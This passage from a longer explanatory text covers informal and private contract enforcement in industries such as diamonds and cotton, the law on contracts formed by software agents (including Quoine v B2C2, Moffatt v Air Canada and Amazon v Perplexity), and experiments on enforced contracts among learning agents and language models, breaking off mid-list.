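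The firms handled disputes just as informally. One purchasing agent said, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." A buyer who cancels an order normally owes the seller its lost profit, but all 10 purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. None of the 12 purchasing agents and 10 sales managers who discussed lawsuits had ever had a contract dispute go through a trial.

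Macaulay found that firms had many reasons besides the law to keep their promises. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. Some buyers sent suppliers report cards, and news of bad service spread through trade associations and country clubs. A lawsuit usually ended the business relationship. This may be why the business contract cases that reached the appeal courts so often came from dealers after a manufacturer had cancelled their franchise, since they had no future business with it to protect.

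The Wisconsin firms could still go to court, and Macaulay noted that legal rights can influence a negotiation even when nobody mentions them. His interviews are therefore good evidence that firms rarely invoke the law, but weak evidence of how they would behave without it. Matthew Braham later objected that the study lacked a proper sample and statistics. Macaulay replied, in remarks that appear in the online *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, that many researchers had found something similar in very different places.

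### Private tribunals for diamonds and cotton

Some industries have set up their own tribunals. In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, Bernstein (1992) studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which had about 2,000 members. Dealers often sell stones on 30 or 60 days' credit, roughly the time a buyer needs to cut them. A handshake and the words "mazel u'broche" (luck and blessing) make a deal binding. Members must take any diamond dispute with another member to the club's arbitrators, who are dealers themselves.

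The club received about 150 disputes a year, and the parties settled most of them before a ruling. Arbitrators had to rule within ten days of a hearing. A New York court could take three years, and an unpaid dealer might have to stop trading in the meantime. The club kept the case secret if the loser paid promptly. If the loser hadn't paid after ten working days, the club posted the loser's photograph and told every other exchange in a world federation of twenty. Orthodox Jewish dealers could also face a rabbinical court with the power to ban them from the Jewish community.

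Exclusion from the club hurt because members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States. But it worked only if other dealers saw a reason to avoid the excluded person. In the early 1980s, the club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the industry in the press but really, according to Bernstein, for publishing a list of diamond prices. Rapaport hadn't broken any contracts, and the club couldn't drive him out of the trade. It eventually readmitted him, and he became one of its arbitrators.

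The American cotton trade has had its own legal system since the mid-1800s. Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, studied it through interviews, surveys and the tribunals' records. A merchant who ignores a tribunal's award risks expulsion from a trade association, which publicises the expulsion widely. Merchants need membership to trade internationally. The textile mills' association doesn't expel anyone, but there are few mills, so news of an unpaid award spreads, and the mill that owes it has trouble buying cotton except at a high price or for cash in advance.

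Cotton tribunals award only the difference between the contract price and the market price. If a late delivery stops a mill's machines, the mill bears that loss. According to the theory of efficient breach, damages this low should lead to too many breaches. But to recover full damages, a mill would have to prove its losses by revealing its costs and profit margin to a merchant who could use them in the next negotiation. Bernstein argues that the threat to a merchant's reputation makes up for the low damages. One trader said, "you do not just breach and pay. This is not done."

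Traders do make allowances, though. In the early 1990s, bad weather made one quality of cotton scarce, and many mills agreed to take a different kind at a different price. Merchants became reluctant to sign long contracts with the mills that didn't. Punishment for cheating is also milder than under grim trigger, where one defection ends cooperation for good. Bernstein describes traders who stop dealing with a cheat for a while, or spread gossip, and then resume cooperating.

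The cotton associations partly address the problem of parties who can't pay. They suspend a merchant who goes bankrupt, and in practice readmit only those who arrange to repay other members in full, including debts that a bankruptcy court has cancelled. A merchant who wants to return can therefore face a penalty greater than everything they own. The rule gives members less protection against the competing claims of a bankrupt firm's other creditors. Most members of one association traded on a handshake until 1987, when more mills were going bankrupt and merchants realised that they needed enforceable contracts to protect their claims.

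Both industries also rely on public law more than the phrase "opting out" suggests. American courts hold diamond dealers to their agreement to arbitrate, and the winner of an arbitration in either trade can ask a court to enforce the award, though winners rarely need to.

### The Maghribi traders

The most disputed case is that of the Maghribis, a group of Jewish traders from North Africa, Sicily and Spain who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could avoid a voyage by having another trader act as his agent in Palermo. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

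Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the Maghribi traders used a *coalition* to keep their agents from cheating them. Members hired only other members as agents and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat later hired an agent, that agent could cheat him without punishment.

Such a boycott works only if merchants who have lost nothing themselves take part. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, explain that in Greif's model these merchants take part because a known cheat is more expensive to hire. Suppose an agent could steal 100. He expects to make 4 more voyages in his present job and another 16 in later jobs with other members. He would lose all 20 if he stole, so a merchant can keep him honest by paying him 5 more per voyage than he could earn elsewhere. A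 known cheat would lose only the 4 voyages, because nobody else will hire him however he behaves now. The merchant would therefore have to pay him an extra 25 per voyage. Each merchant prefers an agent with a clean record for this reason, even if he cares nothing about the victim.

The evidence comes from hundreds of traders' letters preserved in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded papers that might contain the name of God. In one case Greif cites, people accused a Jerusalem trader, Abūn ben Sadaqa, of embezzling another Maghribi's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent.

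Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this account. They point out that Maghribis registered partnerships in Jewish courts, sued there, and sometimes turned to Muslim authorities, who could send soldiers to make a debtor pay. Some worked with Muslim partners, whom a boycott by Maghribis would have threatened much less. Traders didn't always believe the news they heard, and it travelled slowly. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that reputation mattered, but they think it worked mainly between traders who dealt with each other repeatedly.

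Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had never denied the use of courts. He argued that the relevant question was whether courts could stop an agent abroad from cheating. In all the secondary sources his critics cited, he counted only four disputes of this kind in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. He also argued that a few Muslim partners didn't refute a claim about what most traders did. He added that courts helped reputation to work, for example by making cheating public.

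The two sides have moved closer than their language suggests. In their published article, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie say that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. Greif, in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, complains that they first called the legal system the main method of enforcement and later said there was too little evidence to compare it with reputation.

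Greif's count of four disputes is weak evidence either way, because a good enforcement system may seldom have to be used, as he argued elsewhere. The case of Abūn is better evidence for Greif's account, since it suggests that traders avoided a man who hadn't cheated them. But a historian whom Greif quotes reports that Abūn cleared his name and still had little success in finding new associates. If so, traders also boycotted a man they no longer had good reason to think guilty. The letters support the idea that a bad reputation spread beyond the victim, but they don't show that the whole group reliably punished cheats.

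### Neighbors and new customers

In *Order without Law* (1991), Robert Ellickson described how ranchers and their neighbors in Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle without a tribunal. An owner's legal liability depended on whether the land was officially "open" or "closed" range, but the neighbors largely ignored this. They expected owners to control their animals and make up for any damage, and they kept a rough mental account of who owed whom a favor. They gossiped about owners who didn't do their share, and sometimes threatened to harm their animals, but seldom sued for money.

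Case studies like these can't show how much a working court would add, because everyone in the group has the same courts. Surveys of many firms can help. John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff surveyed private manufacturers in Vietnam in the 1990s, when few managers expected any help from courts. Their *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam* (1999) measured trust by how much credit a firm gave its customers. Firms gave more to customers they had known longer or checked beforehand, and to customers who would struggle to find another supplier. They also gave more to customers met through business networks. This advantage lasted as the relationship went on, so McMillan and Woodruff inferred that networks punish customers who default as well as introducing new ones.

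Simon Johnson, John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff surveyed firms in Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. In *Courts and Relational Contracts* (2002), they found that managers who trusted the courts gave more credit to new customers and were more willing to try new suppliers. Existing relationships could continue without much help from courts. This makes sense if a firm doesn't yet know whether a new customer will return often enough for the prospect of future business to keep the customer honest. The pattern also resembles the laboratory markets of Brown and colleagues, where traders without a court stuck to partners they knew.

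The survey measured managers' beliefs about courts, not how well the courts worked. A trusting manager might think well of both courts and strangers, which would produce some of the same pattern. But a trusting disposition should affect old relationships as well as new ones, so it is a less natural explanation for a difference between them.

### What private enforcement needs, and whom it excludes

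The five groups had much in common:

| Group | How people knew whom they were dealing with | How news of cheating spread | What a cheat could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin manufacturers | Long contact between staff | Trade gossip and credit reports | Repeat orders |
| Diamond dealers | Club membership | Notices in every exchange | Supplies and credit |
| Cotton merchants | Association membership | Circulars and gossip | Access to the trade |
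| Maghribi traders | Shared origin and family ties | Letters | Work and trading partners |
| Shasta County ranchers | Neighboring land | Local gossip | Neighbors' goodwill |

They also all expected to deal with each other again. Without a stable identity, a cheat could return under another name. The diamond club prevented one form of this by making members personally liable for awards even when they traded for a company. Someone who expects to deal again may still cheat if a single deal is tempting enough. Dealers usually sold the largest stones at public auction, partly to avoid that risk. A punished member also needs something left to lose. According to Bernstein, the diamond club suspended members more often than it expelled them because an expelled member might as well fight the club in court.

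These conditions may be necessary but not sufficient. *Norms & Law* (2012) observes that research on private legal systems consists mainly of case studies of industry groups. A system that has lasted for a century is easier to study than one that collapsed in its second year, so the case studies are weak evidence of how often such systems fail.

A private tribunal can be better than a court for small member firms. The main cotton tribunal charged members $400 to file a case and refunded the winner, so a small merchant could afford to pursue a large mill. Outsiders had a harder time. The diamond club required two years in the trade, displayed each applicant's photograph for ten days so that members could object, then put new members on probation for two years. Its rules were easier for members' sons and daughters. After the Second World War, the club also refused to deal with Germans, which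 led to an antitrust suit in 1951.

An honest outsider couldn't easily get around this by offering a written contract, because the other dealer would want a better price to cover the cost and uncertainty of a lawsuit. In Greif's account, the coalition would also have shut out a trustworthy merchant who wasn't a Maghribi, although Edwards and Ogilvie found Muslim partners, which suggests that the barrier was not complete. Private enforcement also gives little protection against a party powerful enough to ignore it. Macaulay found that car manufacturers wrote contracts that left their suppliers with few or no legal rights, and a supplier that depended on one manufacturer could hardly threaten to stop selling to it.

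New entrants can also weaken the system for existing members. During a severe downturn, Cotton Grower's *Harmonization of Rules in International Cotton Trade* complained that textile production in developing countries had grown faster than respect for the cotton trade's rules and arbitration awards. The diamond exchanges faced a similar problem as the trade spread to Asia and dealers no longer all knew each other. Their federation encouraged new exchanges with their own arbitrators and considered a shared computer database of judgments. Bernstein expected better information technology to make entry easier, because newcomers could show they were reliable without spending years building personal contacts.

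## Statutes and court decisions on contracts made by software

One firm's program may buy goods from another firm's program without anyone at either firm knowing of the sale until the goods arrive. If the buyer then refuses to pay, a court has to decide whether the programs made a contract and whom it binds. *Attribution* is the legal rule for determining whose act a software agent's action counts as.

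### Contracts that no person read

The usual test of agreement, which looks at each side's words and conduct, is hard to apply to a sale between two programs, because no person on either side was thinking about the sale. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute written in 1999 for American states to adopt, addresses this problem. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted it. Under Maine's version (Maine Legislature, *Automated transaction*), the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the terms they reached. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also covers New York, has a similar rule for programs whose actions are legally attributable to the party to be bound.

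An electronic agent, in this sense, is a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. The law treats it as the user's tool. If a manufacturer's computer orders steel whenever stocks run low, the order is the manufacturer's own act, just as if an employee had typed it. The intention that contract law requires comes from setting up and using the program. The manufacturer can still argue that a hacker sent the order, and the supplier can answer with evidence such as a password or a digital signature. The Act leaves the meaning of the terms, and most of what happens when something goes wrong, to ordinary contract law.

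As enacted in Maine, the statute has a special rule for errors. Suppose a customer wants 10 printers but types 100 on a seller's website. The customer can undo the order if the seller's program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The customer has to notify the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. Sellers can't remove this right in their terms and conditions, but it doesn't arise if they provide a confirmation page.

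This right covers only a mistake that a person makes while dealing with someone else's program. A buyer whose own program orders 100 printers instead of 10 cannot use it and must rely on the general law of mistake. The buyer could still avoid the order if the two firms had agreed to use a procedure for catching errors and only the seller skipped it. The gap was small in 1999, because a purchasing program followed rules that its owner had chosen. The Act's drafters foresaw programs that would learn and write new instructions for themselves, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

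The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) returned to the problem in 2024 with a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Like the American Act, the Model Law starts from the rule that a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it (UNCITRAL, 2025). It also expressly covers systems that can respond differently to the same input, as software agents built on language models often do.

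The Model Law attributes a system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. Without one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited from the action. Attribution can't be denied because the result was unexpected, and a firm can't excuse a breach just by showing that its software caused it.

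An optional article of the Model Law protects users from some unexpected actions by their software agents. The other side can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. For example, if an office has bought ten printers a year from the same supplier for a decade and its agent suddenly orders 10,000, the supplier ought to ask before shipping them. The article is weaker in one way than the American rule on errors, which protects people from their own mistakes. It applies only "unless otherwise agreed", so a seller can try to exclude it in the contract. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some of those drafting the Model Law thought existing law was adequate and worried about interfering with it.

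The Restatement (Third) of Agency also treats a program as a tool, which gives its user less protection than an employer has. A human employee who buys something without permission binds the employer only if the employer's own conduct led the seller to think that the employee had authority. That is why the railway company in DeMott's example couldn't collect from the firm whose email address Arillotta had used. In such cases the seller can normally recover from the employee instead. A tool has no authority to exceed and no money of its own, so a user who is responsible for a tool's results can't argue that it acted without authority.

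### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The general law of mistake depends heavily on what people knew, which makes it hard to apply when two machines form a contract in milliseconds. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed about 98% of the orders that kept its market liquid. B2C2, an English trading firm, traded there using software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software based its prices on other traders' orders and would have stopped if there were too few. Boonen therefore gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling one ether, which was then trading at around 0.04 bitcoin.

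On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own quoting program, which stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days the existing orders dwindled. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin.

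Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, citing the exchange's terms, which called a filled order "irreversible". Quoine replied that the trades had never been valid, because the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore law, one side's mistake about a term makes a contract void if the other side knew of the mistake. If the other side did not know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

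Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening. Four of the five judges held that when contracts come from deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, the court should examine the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program until the contract forms. Someone who notices a counterparty's mistake during that period and leaves the program running to exploit it therefore can't claim not to have known. The test was whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. The judges accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also thought the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. Quoine had therefore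 broken its contract with B2C2.

Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that the court should ask what any trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. He would have let the trades be undone unless an innocent third party had since acquired rights.

Under the majority's rule, oddly, a programmer who thinks carefully about who might accept an absurd price risks losing the bargain, while one who gives it little thought can keep it, unless a court decides that he should have known better. But Mance's rule would give traders who lose money a reason to ask a court to review trades that everyone had agreed to leave to machines. The majority's result was also less harsh than it seems from the prices, because B2C2 was suing the exchange whose own error had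 caused the problem, not the two customers.

UNCITRAL's optional article might have led to the result Mance reached. No customer could reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price, and B2C2 could have been expected to realise this. But B2C2 could have replied that the parties had "otherwise agreed", because the exchange's terms called filled orders irreversible.

The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, and that reasoning is hard to extend to a software agent built on a language model. Boonen chose the number 10 himself, but the company that trains a language model doesn't choose the prices the model will later offer, and may not have considered ether at all. It makes more sense to look at the knowledge of the user who instructs the agent, and the majority said that the knowledge of a person running the program can count. But a user who types one sentence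 and leaves the agent unattended doesn't know much about those prices either. The trial judge expected that the law would have to develop for a computer that "could be said to have a mind of its own".

### The airline and its chatbot

Firms have also tried to avoid responsibility for what their software tells customers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the week and spent months exchanging emails with the airline, which admitted that the chatbot's reply was misleading but did not refund the difference.

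In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

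Moffatt's claim succeeded in tort, as *negligent misrepresentation*, meaning a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract to give Moffatt a refund. The distinction matters because a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might escape a claim for negligent misrepresentation, but not one for breach of contract. Air Canada's contract terms might also have given it a defence, but it never provided the tribunal with a copy.

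Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and C$125 in fees. (The tribunal seems to have made two addition errors, since the fares and taxes it lists give a difference of C$670.88.) Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, and an employee rather than a lawyer argued the airline's side, so the decision is better evidence of how unpromising the airline's argument is than of how a higher court would decide a harder case. The case also suggests what it takes to make a small claim worth bringing. Moffatt had no lawyer, the tribunal decided on written evidence alone, and the airline had already admitted in an email that the chatbot was wrong.

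### Who visits a website

In Moffatt's case, the same company offered the chatbot to customers and used it. With a shopping assistant, one company runs the software and a customer uses it. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity depended on this difference, though the dispute wasn't about a contract of sale.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in software agent, the Assistant, that can log into a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It complained that the Assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept the Assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit,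 which covers the western states, cancelled that order on August 4, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously considered how the hacking law applies to such software.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges read "whoever" to mean a person and considered the Assistant a tool, so only the user or Perplexity could have accessed Amazon's site. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly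 with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The ruling is narrow. The court decided only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify a temporary order, and it sent the case back to the district court. It interpreted laws against hacking and did not decide who must pay when the Assistant buys the wrong thing. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open claims in tort and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. According to Cooley, the outcome could be different for software with more autonomy, or for a company whose own servers contact the website. On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026).

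Both decisions treated the program as a tool and attributed its acts to whoever was using it. This made Air Canada responsible in Moffatt's case but helped Perplexity in Amazon's, where the users were Perplexity's customers. The second result may leave those customers open to lawsuits. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now sue them instead. The judges read the hacking law narrowly partly because they were wary of exposing users to criminal liability, but a claim that a user broke Amazon's terms would be an ordinary contract claim.

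### Laws on harm caused by software

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, deals with harm outside contracts. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. This rules out the kind of argument that Air Canada tried.

The law removes a defence without creating a new right to sue. Suppose a bookkeeping firm's software agent deletes a client's records. The firm can't defend itself by saying that the software acted on its own. The client still has to prove whatever the claim requires, such as carelessness or a breach of contract. The firm can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, that something else caused it, or that the client was partly at fault. In disputes over unpredictable software, the argument about foreseeability may give firms much of the protection that the removed defence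 used to give.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for the harms it covers. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into their own law. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software run on a remote server. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault, so a manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. Contract terms can't exclude this liability.

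These rules make it easier to prove a claim, which is often the hardest step when the evidence is inside someone else's software. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. If a software agent controlling a home's heating lets the pipes freeze and burst, the owner could claim for the ruined floor. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, which is the usual result of a bad purchase.

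### A software agent that spends $2,000 instead of $200

Suppose Rose tells a software agent to buy her a printer for no more than $200. The agent logs into her account with an online shop and orders an office printer for $2,000, the shop's normal price.

Rose almost certainly has a contract with the shop. The order came from her account through a tool she was using, so it counts as her act, and under UNCITRAL's rule the surprising amount makes no difference. The shop had no way of knowing about the $200 limit, so the limit is like a private reservation that a buyer never mentions. The American right to correct errors doesn't help Rose, because the mistake came from her own program and not from her dealings with the shop's program.

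If the shop had known more, the answer could change:

| What happened | Does the contract bind Rose? |
|---|---|
| The order looked ordinary | Almost certainly |
| The software agent told the shop about the $200 limit | Probably not |
| The shop set an absurd price in order to catch careless software | Probably not |
| The shop's software set an absurd price by accident, and nobody noticed | Yes under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, no under Mance's |

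When the shop knows the limit, it can't reasonably believe that Rose has agreed to more. The shop that sets a trap fails the test the Singapore majority applied to Boonen, because it knows that only a mistaken buyer would accept and intends to profit from the mistake. These are predictions from the rules, and a court could disagree, particularly about how obvious a mistake has to be, since a price ten times the usual one is easier to explain than one 250 times the usual.

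Rose may owe less than $2,000 even if the contract binds her. If she cancels before the printer ships, the shop can claim expectation damages. Suppose it makes $300 on each of these printers. If it has plenty in stock, it could claim up to $300, because it could have sold one to Rose and another to the next customer. If this was its last one and the next customer pays the same price, it has lost almost nothing. If the printer has already arrived, Rose's best hope is to return it. Consumers in the European Union can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, with exceptions such as custom-made goods. The United States has no such general right, so there she would depend on the shop's returns policy.

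Her credit card company may not help much either. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use counts as unauthorized only if it was by another person who had no authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A software agent isn't a person, and Rose gave it access to the card.

Rose might also have a claim against the company that provides the software agent. Suppose she can't return the printer but can resell it for $1,500. Her loss is then about $500, not $1,800. If the provider promised that its software would stay within spending limits, she could claim the $500 for breach of contract. But if the contract caps the provider's liability at $100, she may recover only that much. A claim that the provider was careless could also fail, because American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses between parties who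 have a contract. If the provider's website had falsely stated that the limit would hold, she could try the claim that worked for Moffatt.

AB 316 would stop the provider from arguing that the software overspent autonomously, but it wouldn't remove the liability cap. The European directive wouldn't apply, because the loss is purely financial. UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves the relationship between users and providers to other law. Rose would also have to prove what she told the software, and the best record of that may be on the provider's servers.

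The shop faces much less risk, because it has a contract with Rose and normally already has her money. If the payment failed and Rose had no assets, the shop could try to sue the provider, but the provider never agreed to buy a printer, and the usual rule attributes the software's purchase to Rose. So, unless the goods can be returned, the user is the person most likely to bear the loss, despite having the least control over how the software worked. This is a poor result for deterrence, because the provider can make the software obey spending limits but faces an expected sanction close to zero from any single user with a $500 loss.

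### Chains of software agents

The case is harder when Rose's software agent passes part of the job to other programs. Suppose she asks it to arrange a ten-night trip with "$200 for the hotel". It forwards the request to a travel company's software agent, which interprets the amount as $200 a night and sends a request for a room to a booking service's program. That program books a room for $2,000 in total. Each program's response was reasonable given the message it received.

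When a human agent properly appoints another person, called a *subagent*, to do part of the work, the agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Programs can't take on that responsibility, so a court would have to identify the relationships among the people and firms behind them. If Rose has a contract with the travel company, and the travel company has one with the booking service, she can sue the travel company and leave it to recover from the booking service. Ordinary supply chains work this way, and it may be enough when every program belongs to a known firm that has signed a contract with the next.

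Often there may be no such contract. Rose's software agent may have found the travel company's program by itself, a minute before using it, and she may never have heard of either company. It isn't clear then whether that program was another of Rose's tools, a tool the travel company used to sell her a service, or both. The considerations in UNCITRAL's guide support different answers, since Rose benefits from the booking, the travel company controls the program that misread the message, and the booking service deployed the one that placed the order. The Model Law assigns an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", which could describe any of the three.

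The court decisions don't settle this. *Quoine* involved one program on each side and a programmer who could explain in court why he had chosen a number. With three programs, possibly all built on models from other companies, a judge would have to decide whose knowledge matters and might find that nobody had the relevant knowledge. In Amazon's case, the user counted as the visitor because all the traffic passed through her computer. A booking service whose servers contact the hotel's website directly might itself count as the visitor under the hacking laws, even though Rose would still be the party to the hotel contract.

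Rose would also have trouble proving her case. To recover money from anyone, she would have to show where "$200" became "$200 a night", using records held by companies that each have a reason to blame another. The guide acknowledges that AI systems' actions can be hard to explain and trace, but its optional article on unexpected actions doesn't settle who has to prove what.

Firms that deal with each other regularly can avoid some of this by agreeing on attribution in advance, which the Model Law encourages. The European Law Institute, a private organisation of lawyers and academics, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. For businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses that firms could put in their contracts, though the institute had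 not yet approved the May 2026 draft. Such clauses bind only the firms that sign them, and the hotel at the end of Rose's chain, which has kept a room empty for ten nights, may have signed a contract only with the booking service.

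## Experiments with automatically enforced contracts between software agents

Computer scientists have studied contracts between programs in games where the computer running the game also enforces the contracts. If one program agrees to give another ten points, the computer transfers the points, and neither program can prevent it.

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested automatically enforced contracts between programs that learn by trial and error (*reinforcement learning*). Each program starts by acting more or less at random and shifts towards whatever earns it more points. Two such programs learning separately in a prisoner's dilemma tend to end up defecting. In the contract system, first described in a 2022 version of the paper, one learner proposes payments that depend on what each learner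 does. If any learner vetoes the proposal, they all play the original game.

In the cap swap, requiring anyone who keeps a cap to pay the other player 1.5 would be a sufficient deterrent, because the payment is certain and keeping a cap gains a player only 1.

Haupt and colleagues proved that if the learners have a wide enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium gives the group the highest total payoff it can reach. (An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.) The proposer can claim everything above what the others would get without a contract, so the proposer gains most from the contract that produces the largest total. Rose would get 1 without a contract, so Bill can propose that they swap caps and that she also pay him 1. She ends up with 1 and he gets 3, which is efficient but very unequal.

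The team tested the system on simple one-move games and on simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource, with up to eight learners. Learners could refuse a contract but could not break one they had accepted. Contracts raised the group's total reward, but the learners needed a special training method because good contracts are hard to find by trial and error.

### Promises that nobody has to accept

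A simpler system would drop the veto and let each player make binding promises of payment. In *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that this can fail even if promises cost nothing to make, a court always enforces them and everyone knows all the payoffs.

One of their examples is a public good that two people can each pay 5 to support. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gains 2. If only one does, that person loses 1 and the other gains 4. If neither does, both get 0.

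Each could promise to pay the other for contributing, but either could do better with a different strategy. Suppose Bill promises to pay Rose 1.1 if she contributes and he doesn't, and to return anything she pays him for contributing. Bill then has no reason to contribute. Rose gets 0.1 by contributing alone and 0 by refusing, so she contributes, and Bill gets 2.9. Rose could do the same to Bill. Joint contribution can't be an equilibrium, because it is worth only 4 in total, too little to give them 2.9 each. The result depends on the payoffs, since in the cap swap this strategy would earn Bill slightly less than the 2 he gets from an honest swap.

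Promises can even reduce the players' total payoff in a game that would have gone well without them. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of two players who must each swerve or go straight. If only the first swerves, they get 1 and 2. If only the second swerves, they get 2 and 0, and if both go straight, each loses 10. The first player can promise to pay the second 20 if only the first swerves. Swerving is then so expensive for the first player that the second can be sure the first will go straight, and has to swerve. The first player gains 1 and never pays the 20, but the total payoff falls from 3 to 2.

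Geffner and colleagues propose two solutions. In the first, the players vote after making their promises, and any player can cancel all of them. The second limits promises to small amounts, made over many rounds that continue only while everyone agrees. If a player tries to grab an advantage, the others can stop before it gets large and return to the original equilibrium. With minor exceptions, both methods make it possible to reach any outcome that has the highest total payoff and leaves everyone better off than before, but neither guarantees that the players will reach one.

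### Six language models and four dilemmas

Language models can read the rules of a contract system, so they don't have to learn it by trial and error. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They told each model to maximize its own points and gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1.

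One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma with the cap-swap payoffs. In the *traveler's dilemma*, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus $2 and the other gets the lower price minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge $2. In the *public goods game*, three players can each put a point into a pot, which grows by half and is split equally, so contributors get back only half of each point they put in. In the *trust game*, an investor decides whether to hand over another $4 to a business that will quadruple it, and the owner decides whether to share the proceeds.

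In the contract version, each model first proposed a payment for each action, for instance that anyone who keeps a cap pays 2 to the other player. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes went forward. Finally, each model decided whether to sign. The contract took effect only if all of them signed, and the game then made the payments.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other mechanisms:

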